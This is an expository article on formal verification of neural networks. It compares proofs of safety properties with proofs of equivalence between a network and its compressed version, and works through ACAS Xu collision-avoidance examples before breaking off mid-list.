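# Verifying equivalence versus verifying safety properties of neural networks: what each guarantees and what each requires

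## The two questions and the terms they use

Formally verifying a neural network means proving a mathematical statement about its behavior on every input in some region. Testing covers only the inputs someone tried, and even a small region, such as an image and all its slightly brighter and darker versions, contains far more inputs than anyone could try. The proof techniques come from software verification, where engineers prove properties of the programs that run in cars, aircraft and medical devices.

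Two kinds of statement are common: safety properties, which are written requirements that a single network must meet, and equivalence properties, which require two networks to agree. Equivalence matters mostly because of compression. Kleine Büning (2022) points out in *Formal Verification of Industrial Software and Neural Networks* that the control units of cars and airplanes have little energy and memory to spare, so they run a reduced version of the originally trained network. Someone then has to establish what still holds for the reduced version.

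### Networks and their compressed versions

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer, without loops. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies an activation function to each resulting number. Each number this produces is the output of one neuron. In a ReLU network the activation function is max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, though the last layer often omits it. The network is a function f from n real numbers to m real numbers. A small example in Albarghouthi (2021), *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, computes max(0, 2x + 1), whose graph has a single bend at x = −0.5. Large ReLU networks also compute functions made of linear pieces, but with many more bends. In a classifier, the m outputs are scores for m classes, and the predicted class is the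 one with the highest score. In regression, the outputs are the predicted values.

Pruning removes neurons or connections that contribute little to the result. Developers often retrain the network afterwards to recover lost accuracy.

Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits. It divides each weight by a scale factor, rounds to the nearest integer and clamps the result to the range the bits can represent. In an example from *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025), a weight of 1.24 becomes 1.2 and one of −2.35 becomes −2.4. Many quantized networks also round the values that pass between layers.

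Distillation, or student-teacher training, trains a new, smaller network to reproduce the outputs of the larger one. The new network need not share any weights with the original, unlike a pruned or quantized network, whose structure comes from the original.

The original is the reference network, f below, and its cheaper version is the compressed network, g.

### Obeying a specification, agreeing with a reference

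A specification is a pair of conditions (P, Q), with P on the input and Q on the output. The first question is whether

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)),

that is, whether the output satisfies Q whenever the input satisfies P. To ask it about the compressed network, put g in place of f. The specification is a safety property if Q excludes outputs that people consider dangerous or wrong. One of Albarghouthi's examples is a robot controller: P holds when there is an obstacle to the robot's right, and Q holds when the network chooses any direction except right. The most studied specification is local robustness. There P admits every input within a small distance r of one fixed input, and Q demands that the network give them all the same class as the fixed one.

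The second question compares f with g. Exact equality would be too much to ask, since training involves chance and compression alters the weights on purpose. Kleine Büning describes two ways to relax it: tolerate a small difference, or require agreement only on part of the input space. Proofs usually do both. For an input region X and a tolerance ε, the question is whether

for all x in X: ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε.

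If so, the networks are ε-equivalent on X. The double bars stand for a distance between output vectors, here the largest difference in any one output. (Some definitions use < instead of ≤, which makes no practical difference.) For classifiers there is a version that looks only at the chosen class:

for all x in X: argmax f(x) = argmax g(x),

where argmax picks the position of the highest score. This is Top-1 equivalence. It needs a rule for ties, and Kleine Büning's rule is to take the first of the tied classes.

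*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends ε-equivalence for regression and Top-1 equivalence for classification, and describes the latter as more relaxed. The recommendation makes sense, but neither property implies the other. Suppose f scores two classes 0.51 and 0.49 while g scores them 0.49 and 0.51. Each score differs by only 0.02, yet the networks choose different classes. Conversely, two classifiers can choose the same class for every input even if one scores that class at 0.99 and the other at 0.51.

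ε-equivalence is not transitive, which matters when compressing a network in stages. If a pruned network stays within 0.1 of the original, and a quantized copy of the pruned network stays within 0.1 of that, the quantized copy is only guaranteed to stay within 0.2 of the original. Top-1 equivalence on a fixed region does hold between the first and last networks if it holds at every stage.

### What each question needs

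| | Safety property | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | one | two, with matching inputs and outputs |
| Input region | the inputs that satisfy P | X |
| What someone must write down | the output condition Q | a measure of agreement, with a value for ε if it is a distance |
| What someone must trust | that (P, Q) captures the real requirement | that the reference network behaves well on X |

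For the first question, the hard part is usually the specification. Albarghouthi recalls that in 1949 Alan Turing proved a small program correct by showing that it computed the factorial. Turing could do this because the factorial has a definition. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, so nobody can prove that a network recognizes cats correctly. We can only specify particular things the network should or should not do. Albarghouthi sides with those who think specification is harder than verification, but the difficulty depends very much on the data. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) note in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that requirements have a clear meaning when the inputs are physical quantities such as speeds and distances. With images, it is hard even to say which inputs P should admit.

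Equivalence avoids this problem. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) counts it among the specifications that are comparatively easy to formalize, because the reference network supplies the required outputs, which nobody could write down directly. However, an equivalence proof does not rule out mistakes in the reference network. If both networks classify a pedestrian as a shadow, they agree on that input, so the mistake does not prevent the proof from succeeding.

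When comparing two image classifiers, a useful choice of X is a set of real images and their near neighbors. Requiring agreement on every possible input is less useful because most combinations of pixels are noise that nobody needs to classify, and Albarghouthi considers such agreement highly unlikely.

Until recently, the second question was also awkward to express in a form that tools accept. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the common language for verification queries, assumed a single network, so users first had to merge the two into one (a product network). Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that nobody deploys the merged file. Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks.

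### How a verifier looks for an answer

Both questions are about whether a statement holds for all inputs in a given set, and a verifier looks for a counterexample. For a safety property, this is an x that satisfies P while f(x) fails Q. For equivalence, it is an x in X where the two networks differ by more than ε. The verifier tries a quick search first. PyRAT, for instance, runs the network on random points and on inputs from adversarial attacks, which are searches designed to provoke an error. An input that violates the statement disproves it, but if the search finds none, the question is still open because only finitely many points have been tried.

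The verifier next bounds the outputs by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce on the region and possibly others. If everything in that set satisfies Q, so does the network. The simplest over-approximation gives each neuron its own interval, but intervals don't capture how two quantities depend on each other. Lemesle and colleagues give the example of x − x for x between −1 and 1, which interval arithmetic places between −2 and 2. This is a serious defect for verifying equivalence, which requires bounding the difference between two outputs computed from the same input.

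Zonotopes do keep that record. A zonotope expresses each quantity as a center plus a weighted sum of noise terms e₁, e₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1, and quantities that depend on the same input share noise terms. In another example from the PyRAT paper, two outputs have the form

y₀ = 3e₁ + 2e₂ − 2 and y₁ = e₁ + 2e₂.

Taken separately, y₀ ranges over [−7, 3] and y₁ over [−3, 3], and these ranges are not enough to determine whether y₀ ≤ y₁. In the difference y₀ − y₁, the e₂ terms cancel and leave 2e₁ − 2, which is never above zero, so y₀ ≤ y₁ holds.

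Zonotopes pass through the weights and biases of a layer exactly. Only the ReLU can force an approximation. Say its input lies in [l, u]. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0, and if l ≥ 0, the output equals the input. When l < 0 < u the ReLU is unstable: its graph has a bend inside the region, and no single straight line follows it. The standard rule, as Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, state it, encloses the graph in a slanted band:

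y = λx + μ + μe, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where e is a new noise term. The lower edge of the band is the line λx, which touches the bend at zero. The upper edge runs through the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The vertical distance between the edges is −ul/(u − l), which is positive because l is negative. Half of it lifts the center line above the lower edge, and the noise term covers the other half in each direction, which is why the same μ appears twice.

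For an input in [−1, 1] the slope is 1/2 and μ is 1/4, so

y = 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25.

At x = 1 the band covers 0.5 to 1, at x = 0 it covers 0 to 0.5, and at x = −1 it covers −0.5 to 0. The true outputs, 1, 0 and 0, lie on its edges, but the band also contains negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces.

Suppose we want to prove that this output never falls below −0.1. This is true, but we cannot prove it from the band, which reaches down to −0.5. The band is lowest at x = −1, so that point is the natural candidate for a counterexample. But the real function outputs 0 there, so the counterexample is spurious and comes from the approximation. Splitting the region at the bend fixes this. The output is exactly 0 for x ≤ 0 and exactly x for x ≥ 0, so we can prove the statement in each half without approximation.

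Branch and bound applies this to whole networks. In the version of Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, the verifier takes an unsolved piece of the problem and bounds it. If the bounds prove the statement there, the piece is finished. Otherwise the verifier runs the real network on the candidate counterexample. A real violation ends the search; a spurious one leads to a split on some unstable neuron, and both halves go back on the list. (Other methods cut up the input region instead.)

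Splitting the neuron with the widest input range does not always remove the most error. Li and colleagues compare a neuron with inputs in [−2, 18] to one with inputs in [−4, 4]. At a candidate where their inputs are 8 and 0, the upper edge exceeds the true output by 1 for the first neuron and by 2 for the second, so splitting the second removes more error.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output O must satisfy O + 2.5 ≥ 0. The verifier returns a number for the whole problem and for each piece it splits the problem into, and a positive number proves that the specification holds there. The first attempt returns −2.1 and a spurious counterexample, so the verifier splits the problem in two. Both halves also produce spurious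 counterexamples, so it splits each of them. Two of the four resulting pieces return 0.4 and are proved. The third returns −0.3 and another spurious counterexample. The fourth returns −1.4 and an input on which the real network violates the specification. The verifier then stops, leaving the third piece unresolved, because one real counterexample is enough to show that the specification doesn't hold.

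The problem's computational hardness shows up in the number of pieces, which can reach 2ᵏ with k unstable neurons. The same methods can be used to verify equivalence. The verifier either bounds f and g separately and subtracts the bounds, or bounds their difference layer by layer, which is called differential verification.

### Proved, violated, timeout

"Proved" means that the statement holds for every input in the region, but gives no information about inputs outside it. "Violated" means that the verifier has returned a counterexample. A timeout means that the verifier reached its time limit without either result. Some tools, such as PyRAT, also return "unknown" when their approximations are too loose to decide, which also leaves the question undecided for the user. Tool output can confuse newcomers because the query describes a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that none exists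 and the property holds, while "satisfiable" means that the property is violated.

Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network, or both networks, on the counterexample. The rules of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, rely on this. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that when two tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that reports a violation. A proof that there is no violation can't be checked as quickly, so confidence in it depends largely on the quality of the verifier.

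In a safety check, a counterexample is an input on which the network violates the written requirement. In an equivalence check, it is an input on which the two networks' outputs differ by more than the tolerance or their predicted classes differ. It does not show which network is wrong, and the compressed one may be right. A timeout is not evidence for either answer in either check, because more time or a better tool could still produce a proof or a counterexample.

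A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false statement, and complete if it always reaches a correct yes or no given enough time. Computing bounds once is typically sound but not complete. Branch and bound adds completeness for ReLU networks, since they have finitely many neurons to split. The time needed can be very long, so complete verifiers still time out. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses a weaker definition of completeness, which requires only that a verifier confirm every true statement. By that definition, a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, though not sound.

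A verifier's soundness generally covers the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depends on such details of the machine, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. PyRAT can round every operation pessimistically, which keeps its proof about the real-valued function sound but does not extend that proof to a particular machine. Compression often changes the number format, so a claim about a compressed network should name the arithmetic it assumes. VNN-LIB 2.0, by Roy and colleagues, requires a query to declare the numeric type of each network's inputs and outputs.

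## How the two checks relate, worked on a two-neuron network

The network

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Only the first neuron is active for positive x and only the second for negative x, so the output is the absolute value of x. Take the inputs from −1 to 1 as the region and "the output is at most 1.05" as the safety property. The output peaks at 1, at both ends of the region, so f satisfies the property with a margin of 0.05.

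Suppose compression changes the two input weights from 1 and −1 to 1.04 and −1.04. The copy then outputs 1.04 times the absolute value of x. Its maximum output is 1.04, which is safe, and it differs from the reference network by at most 0.04. With weights of 1.10 and −1.10, the largest difference is 0.10, which may still look like a close copy, but x = 1 now gives 1.10 and is a counterexample to the property. Pruning both neurons leaves a network that outputs 0 everywhere. This network is safe but useless, and it differs from the reference by 1 at the ends of the region.

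The reference itself can also be unsafe. If it has weights of 1.20, an exact copy is ε-equivalent to it for every ε ≥ 0, and both networks output 1.20 at x = 1.

| Reference | Compressed network | Largest difference | Highest output of the copy | Output at most 1.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights 1.20 | weights 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 | violated |
| weights 1.00 | weights 1.04 | 0.04 | 1.04 | proved |
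| weights 1.00 | weights 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 | violated |
| weights 1.00 | both neurons pruned | 1 | 0 | proved |

The rows are in order of increasing difference, and the verdicts alternate, so the size of the difference does not by itself determine whether a copy is safe.

### When a safety proof carries over

What connects the two checks is the margin. Suppose f satisfies the property with margin m, so that f(x) ≤ 1.05 − m everywhere in the region, and suppose g is ε-equivalent to f there. Then for every x in the region

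g(x) ≤ f(x) + ε ≤ 1.05 − m + ε,

and the right-hand side is at most 1.05 whenever ε ≤ m. This is the transfer rule: if the reference network satisfies a property with a margin of at least ε, every ε-equivalent network satisfies it on the same region. The rule proves the copy with weights 1.04 safe, since 0.04 is less than 0.05. It gives no verdict on the copy with weights 1.10.

The rule requires two proofs, and the one about the reference must be stronger than an ordinary safety proof. Proving that f is at most 1.05 leaves no guaranteed margin, so using the rule with ε = 0.04 requires proving that f never exceeds 1.01. If either proof times out, the copy's safety remains undecided. It also remains undecided if there is a counterexample to the tighter bound, because a reference that reaches 1.02 is still safe, and its copy may be too.

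Many properties compare or combine several outputs and have the form a₁y₁ + … + aₘyₘ ≤ b. If no output changes by more than ε, the left-hand side changes by at most (|a₁| + … + |aₘ|)ε, so the reference network must satisfy the inequality with at least that much slack to guarantee that the other network satisfies it too.

Violations can carry over as well. If the reference exceeds the bound by more than ε at some input, every ε-equivalent network also exceeds it at that input. For example, the reference with weights 1.20 exceeds the bound by 0.15 at x = 1, so any network within 0.10 of it outputs at least 1.10 there and also violates the property.

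The rule is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The network with both neurons pruned differs from f by twenty times the margin and is still safe, because its output is never above f's and only a higher output could break an upper bound. The rule can also miss a safe network because it compares the largest difference with the smallest margin, and the two may occur at different inputs. For example, a copy that always outputs 1 differs from f by 1 at x = 0, where the margin is 1.05, and agrees with f exactly at the two ends, where the margin is only 0.05. Comparing the difference with the margin at each input would prove this copy safe, but comparing ε with the smallest margin would not.

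An equivalence check can be relaxed to require agreement in one direction only. *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (2024) does this for classifiers and sets out to prove that one network decides correctly whenever the other does. Its motivating example is a wearable device that detects heart attacks or epileptic seizures with a compact version of a medical-grade network. This property can hold even when the compact network corrects the original's mistakes, whereas a Top-1 equivalence check would count each correction as a violation.

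### Classifiers need twice the margin

Suppose f gives its highest score to class k. In an ε-equivalent network the winning score may drop by ε while a rival score, for class j, rises by ε, so

g_k − g_j ≥ (f_k − ε) − (f_j + ε) = (f_k − f_j) − 2ε.

If the top score leads every other score by more than 2ε, the class cannot change. This is the slack formula with weights 1 and −1. With a smaller lead, the class can change. For example, at ε = 0.10, the scores (2.00, 1.90) may become (1.91, 1.99), which changes the class even though each score moved by only 0.09. A lead of exactly 0.20 can shrink to a tie, which the tie-breaking rule settles.

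A proof of ε-equivalence therefore guarantees Top-1 equivalence only where the reference network's highest output exceeds its second highest by more than 2ε. This gap shrinks to zero at a boundary between two classes, so if the region contains such a boundary, no positive ε can guarantee Top-1 equivalence across the whole region.

### Equivalence as a property of one larger network

Merging two networks into a product network lets a single-network verifier check their equivalence. For f and its copy g with weights 1.04, the product network has four hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(1.04x) and ReLU(−1.04x). Its output layer adds the first two and subtracts the others, which gives −0.04 times the absolute value of x. The networks f and g are ε-equivalent if and only if this output stays between −ε and ε, which is an ordinary property of one network.

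*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) gives the general construction of such a product network. The first layer stacks the two weight matrices so that both halves receive the same input. Each later layer places the two matrices on the diagonal of a larger one and fills the rest with zeros, which keeps the halves from mixing. A final layer subtracts one network's outputs from the other's. If the compressed network has fewer layers, the construction adds layers that pass their values on unchanged until the depths match.

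*Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers* (Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar, 2024) uses the absolute difference between outputs a and b. It computes this as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), which is this section's two-neuron network applied to a − b.

Top-1 equivalence requires checking more cases. For each class, the method in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* restricts the region to inputs that the reference network assigns to that class, then checks that no other class scores higher in the second network. Ten classes require ten restricted regions and up to 90 comparisons.

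According to the same paper, joining the networks makes the weight matrices considerably larger, and padding the shallower network loses the advantage of its small size. The bounds can also become looser, as they did for x − x. Subtracting the exact output ranges, [0, 1] for f and [0, 1.04] for the copy, gives a difference of anywhere between −1.04 and 1, although the true difference always stays within [−0.04, 0]. Teuber and colleagues note that such errors build up separately in the two halves, which is the reason for differential verification.

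### From a computed difference to a safety verdict

So far we have chosen ε in advance. A verifier can also compute ε by bounding the largest output of the product network on the region, and then use that bound to judge safety.

Mo and Xiang (2024), in *Maximum output discrepancy computation for convolutional neural network compression*, do this for image classifiers. Their method returns a guaranteed error range for each class score. Adding these ranges to the original network's reachable outputs gives a set that must contain the compressed network's outputs, which can be compared with the safety requirement. They tested the method on VGG16, a standard image network, trained to sort small color pictures into ten classes. Quantization cut its size from 30.0 to 7.6 megabytes. The input region was a picture of an airplane with small changes allowed in its top left corner.

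The original network scored "airplane" at 16.02, and the computed range for the quantized network was 43.10 to 46.57. No other class could score above 10.35 in the quantized network, so "airplane" wins. The 2ε rule could not have shown this, because the scores differ by up to about 30 and the original's lead over its closest rival was only 12. The error ranges can show it because they give the direction of each change as well as its size. However, the published figures start from the original's scores on the unchanged picture, and a guarantee for every altered picture has to start from the original's scores on all of them.

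The transfer also works from the small network to the large one. Xiang and Shao used it in 2022 to speed up verification of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system with 45 networks of 300 hidden neurons each. For 27 of these networks, they trained a replacement with only 20 hidden neurons and computed ε for each pair. They then widened the set of unsafe outputs by ε and checked whether the small network could reach the widened set. If the small network could not reach it, the large network was safe.

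This proved 18 of the 27 safe and left nine uncertain. Verifying the nine originals directly showed that three were unsafe and six were safe. Among the safe networks, ε was at most 0.0254 for the 18 that the method resolved and at least 0.0369 for the six that it missed.

Xiang and Shao call the time saved significant, and the check for one network did fall from 29 seconds to 0.35. By the published times, though, the overall saving is about a fifth. The nine uncertain networks still need direct verification, and they include the slowest ones, accounting for about 1,790 of the 2,240 seconds that all 27 originals took. The estimated saving also appears to leave out the time needed to compute ε, which requires analyzing a product network that contains the whole original.

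The follow-up paper, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Shao, 2023), encloses the original network's outputs in the reduced network's outputs plus a ball. It gives the ball's radius as half the largest difference between the two networks, but the radius has to be the full difference. For example, the copy with both neurons pruned always outputs 0, and its largest difference from f is 1. The printed radius of one half would place every output of f between −0.5 and 0.5, yet f(1) = 1, so a verifier that used this radius could prove false statements.

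If the computed difference is too large for the available margin, retraining may reduce it. In *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation* (2024), Mo, Yang and colleagues quantized a handwritten-digit classifier, and its accuracy on the test set fell from 98% to 91%. They used the computed differences to set new training targets, retrained the quantized network, and repeated this until the differences were small enough. Accuracy on the whole test set returned to 98%. On ten randomly chosen images, the mean difference fell from between 0.42 and 0.83 to between 0.06 and 0.15. The bounds on the difference cover only the neighborhoods of those ten images.

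### Networks inside a feedback loop

The transfer rule covers one run of the network. In a control system, the output affects the next input, and small differences can grow. If the two-neuron network starts at x = 1 and each output becomes the next input, the reference outputs 1 at every step. The copy with weights 1.04 outputs 1.04, then 1.0816, which exceeds the 1.05 bound. The proofs are still correct, but they don't apply to the second step because the copy's input, 1.04, is outside the region they covered and the two networks no longer receive the same input.

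Habeeb and colleagues therefore use a stronger notion of closeness, which allows for different inputs:

‖f(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε for all x₁ and x₂ in the region.

They apply it to systems whose next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the current state and u is the network's output. If both systems start in the same state, then after k steps their states differ by at most

‖B‖ε(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r), with r = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L,

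provided r is not 1. A safety proof for the original system carries over if its reachable states stay at least this far from the unsafe ones.

Whether the bound stays useful over many steps depends on whether r is below 1. In the rocket-landing example, with L = 1 and ε = 2, one version of the dynamics has r = 0.901 and the other r = 1.101. After ten steps the bounds are still fairly close, at 1.31 and 3.20. After 100 steps the first is about 2 and the second is about 30,000, which is useless as a guarantee. The measured deviations were always smaller than the bound, but a measured run covers only one starting state.

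### A safety property as an equivalence question

The product network turns an equivalence check into a property check. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* does the reverse to show that checking ε-equivalence is at least as hard as checking properties. It constructs a second network whose output differs from the first network's by more than ε on exactly the inputs that violate the property.

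For "the output is at most 1.05", with a tolerance of 0.10, a simplified version of the construction is

t(x) = f(x) + ReLU(f(x) − 0.95).

The networks f and t differ by ReLU(f(x) − 0.95), which is at most 0.10 if and only if f(x) is at most 1.05. For the reference with weights 1.00, the difference never exceeds 0.05, so f and t are equivalent and the property holds. If the copy with weights 1.10 replaces f, the difference at x = 1 is 0.15, so that input is a counterexample to both the equivalence and the property.

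The full construction handles any number of linear conditions on inputs and outputs. It adds ReLU neurons that find the condition furthest from being met, using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), and the number of extra neurons stays modest. The second network has no practical use, since whoever builds it has to write the specification into it. The construction shows only that a fast general method for checking ε-equivalence would also give one for checking properties.

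### The same hardness, different costs

For ReLU networks, finding a violation is NP-complete whether the requirement is a property made of linear conditions, ε-equivalence or Top-1 equivalence. A proposed violation is quick to check, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Proving that no violation exists is coNP-complete. Teuber and colleagues proved the Top-1 result. A change of class involves a strict inequality, since one score must be greater than another, so they first had to show that the single-network problem remains NP-complete when all its conditions are strict. Quantized networks need a separate analysis.

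These results concern the hardest possible networks and ignore polynomial factors, so they are of little use for predicting how hard a given pair is to check. The product network of f and its copy has four unstable ReLUs, which could in principle be on or off in 16 combinations, but all four bend at x = 0, so only two combinations occur. In larger networks, the bends of a lightly altered copy usually lie near the reference's bends without coinciding. According to the *Geometric Path Enumeration* paper, this can double the splitting work, and the thin slices between bends can cause numerical problems in the solver. In one case the solver returned very different maxima for the same problem.

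In that paper's experiments, running time depended heavily on the method and the pair of networks. Its tool, NNEquiv, pushes sets of inputs through both networks in turn, while MILPEquiv encodes both networks as a single optimization problem. On a retrained ACAS Xu network with ε = 0.05, NNEquiv finished in 167 seconds and MILPEquiv timed out after three hours. On a medium-sized digit classifier with Top-1 equivalence, MILPEquiv took 4 seconds and NNEquiv took 95. A third tool, ReluDiff, which uses differential verification, was quick when the copy's weights differed from the original's by about 0.00009 on average. On retrained copies, where they differed by about 0.48, it was slow and timed out at the tighter tolerances.

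Finding a violation also tends to take less time than proving there is none. With a two-minute limit per region, NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890 of 900 regions known to contain a disagreement, and MILPEquiv found one in 305. Habeeb and colleagues saw the same pattern with their stronger notion of closeness. Pairs that failed the check usually failed within seconds, while proofs took longer and slowed down as the networks grew.

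## Collision avoidance networks (ACAS Xu): proving safety properties

ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for which Xiang and Shao trained smaller networks, is designed for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, the system advises its own aircraft (the ownship) whether to turn and in which direction. Researchers often use its neural networks to test tools that verify safety properties. These networks are themselves a compressed replacement for a much larger table.

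### From a table to 45 networks

The system's designers modeled each encounter as a sequence of decisions with uncertain outcomes and calculated a score for each advisory in each state. The resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the scores vary smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but the remaining scores, for 120 million states and five advisories, still took up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a network of about 600,000 parameters, which takes up 2.4 MB, to reproduce the scores (*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

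The difference between ε-equivalence and Top-1 equivalence mattered in their training. An ordinary error measure kept the network's scores close to the table's, but the best two scores are often nearly equal, so small errors changed the advisory. Where the table advised a turn, the network gave the same advisory only 72–74% of the time. A heavier penalty for errors that could change the order of the scores raised this to 90–94%. With this penalty, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of all states in the table. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had a slightly lower collision risk than the table.

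*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified a later version, which replaces the single network with 45 smaller ones to make lookups faster. Together they need less than 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time in seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ to the intruder measured from the ownship's heading, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's, and the two speeds v_own and v_int. Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second.

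The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The system chooses the option with the lowest score, whereas the classifiers described so far choose the highest. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The reference here is a table rather than a network, so a pruned or quantized ACAS Xu network approximates a network that already approximates the table.

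### Ten properties and 171 queries

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. Property 1 says that if the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold:

ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 ⇒ score of "clear of conflict" ≤ 1500.

Property 2 has the same input conditions and requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score, which would make it the worst choice. Property 3 says that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching:

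If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

The Reluplex verifier extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU as a pair of variables, one for the input and one for the output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU constraint. It repairs violated constraints one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Most ReLUs never need a split. For property 8, the search went 69 splits deep, out of a possible 300.

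| Property | Networks | Proved | Violated | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 171 | 130 | 36 | 5 |

Property 4 resembles property 3, except that the intruder is flying away more slowly than the ownship. The last six properties each concern one network. Property 7, for example, requires that a particular network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. This property covers that network's entire input range, which made it too hard for Reluplex.

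Rounding errors could make these verdicts wrong, because Reluplex computes in floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues state that their safeguards against such errors do not guarantee soundness. The errors have produced wrong results in practice. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that Reluplex returned spurious counterexamples on two safe ACAS Xu networks.

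Later verifiers have settled the open queries. The ACAS Xu benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) has 186 queries, because it runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Three tools solved every query within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving that the property holds in 139 and is violated in 47. Property 1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex timed out. Reluplex took about 110 hours in total to prove it for the other 41, while PyRAT, on newer hardware, took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the 45.

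One counterexample shows that a property fails somewhere, but not how much of the region is affected. Proving parts of the region safe narrows down where violations can occur. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) split the region of one property into 262,144 pieces and proved 163,915 of them safe, so any violations must lie in the remaining 37%.

### What the proofs leave open

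The properties cover small regions of the input space. The system operates at distances of up to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), with ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. By volume, the region of property 3 is about one forty-millionth of a network's input space. Volume is a crude measure, since a near head-on encounter matters more than most, but the proof does not cover an intruder 1,900 feet away.

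The output conditions are weak too. Property 3 rules out one advisory and accepts the other four, so a network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it. Property 1 limits a score but does not require the network to choose "clear of conflict".

Property 3 does not show that the aircraft will avoid each other. It covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and whose speeds add up to at least 1,940 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, no turn the system can advise will keep them 500 feet apart, and the decisions that could prevent the collision come much earlier. The property is still a reasonable check that the network has learned something sensible about head-on encounters.

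The proofs also do not show that the networks agree with the table. The ten properties leave most of the scores unconstrained, so two networks could satisfy all ten and still give different advisories almost everywhere else. Comparing a network with the table is a separate task, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes for a hybrid design that keeps the lookup table alongside the networks. Checking property 8 did reveal one disagreement, however. The property requires the network to advise either weak left or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large, the previous advisory was weak left, and the intruder is behind and to the right on nearly the same heading. Reluplex found an input where the network gave neither advisory and contradicted the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

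Finally, each property concerns a single decision, but ACAS Xu makes a new decision every second. It does so in a feedback loop like the one with the two-neuron network.

### Following repeated decisions

A closed-loop analysis includes the motion of the aircraft as well as the network. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports such an analysis for a simplified relative of ACAS Xu with smaller networks and fixed speeds. It took 227 hours of processor time. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) set out to cover the full range of speeds and all 45 networks.

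One method rounds the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before each decision. This quantization applies only to the network's inputs, not its weights. Because the grid has finitely many cells, verification only requires running the network once per cell, rather than bounding its output over a region.

The search then works backward from collisions. Bak and Tran count a state as unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. They divide all such states into 1,267,200 pieces and treat each piece as follows:

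1. Compute exactly which states, one second earlier, lead into the piece under a given advisory.
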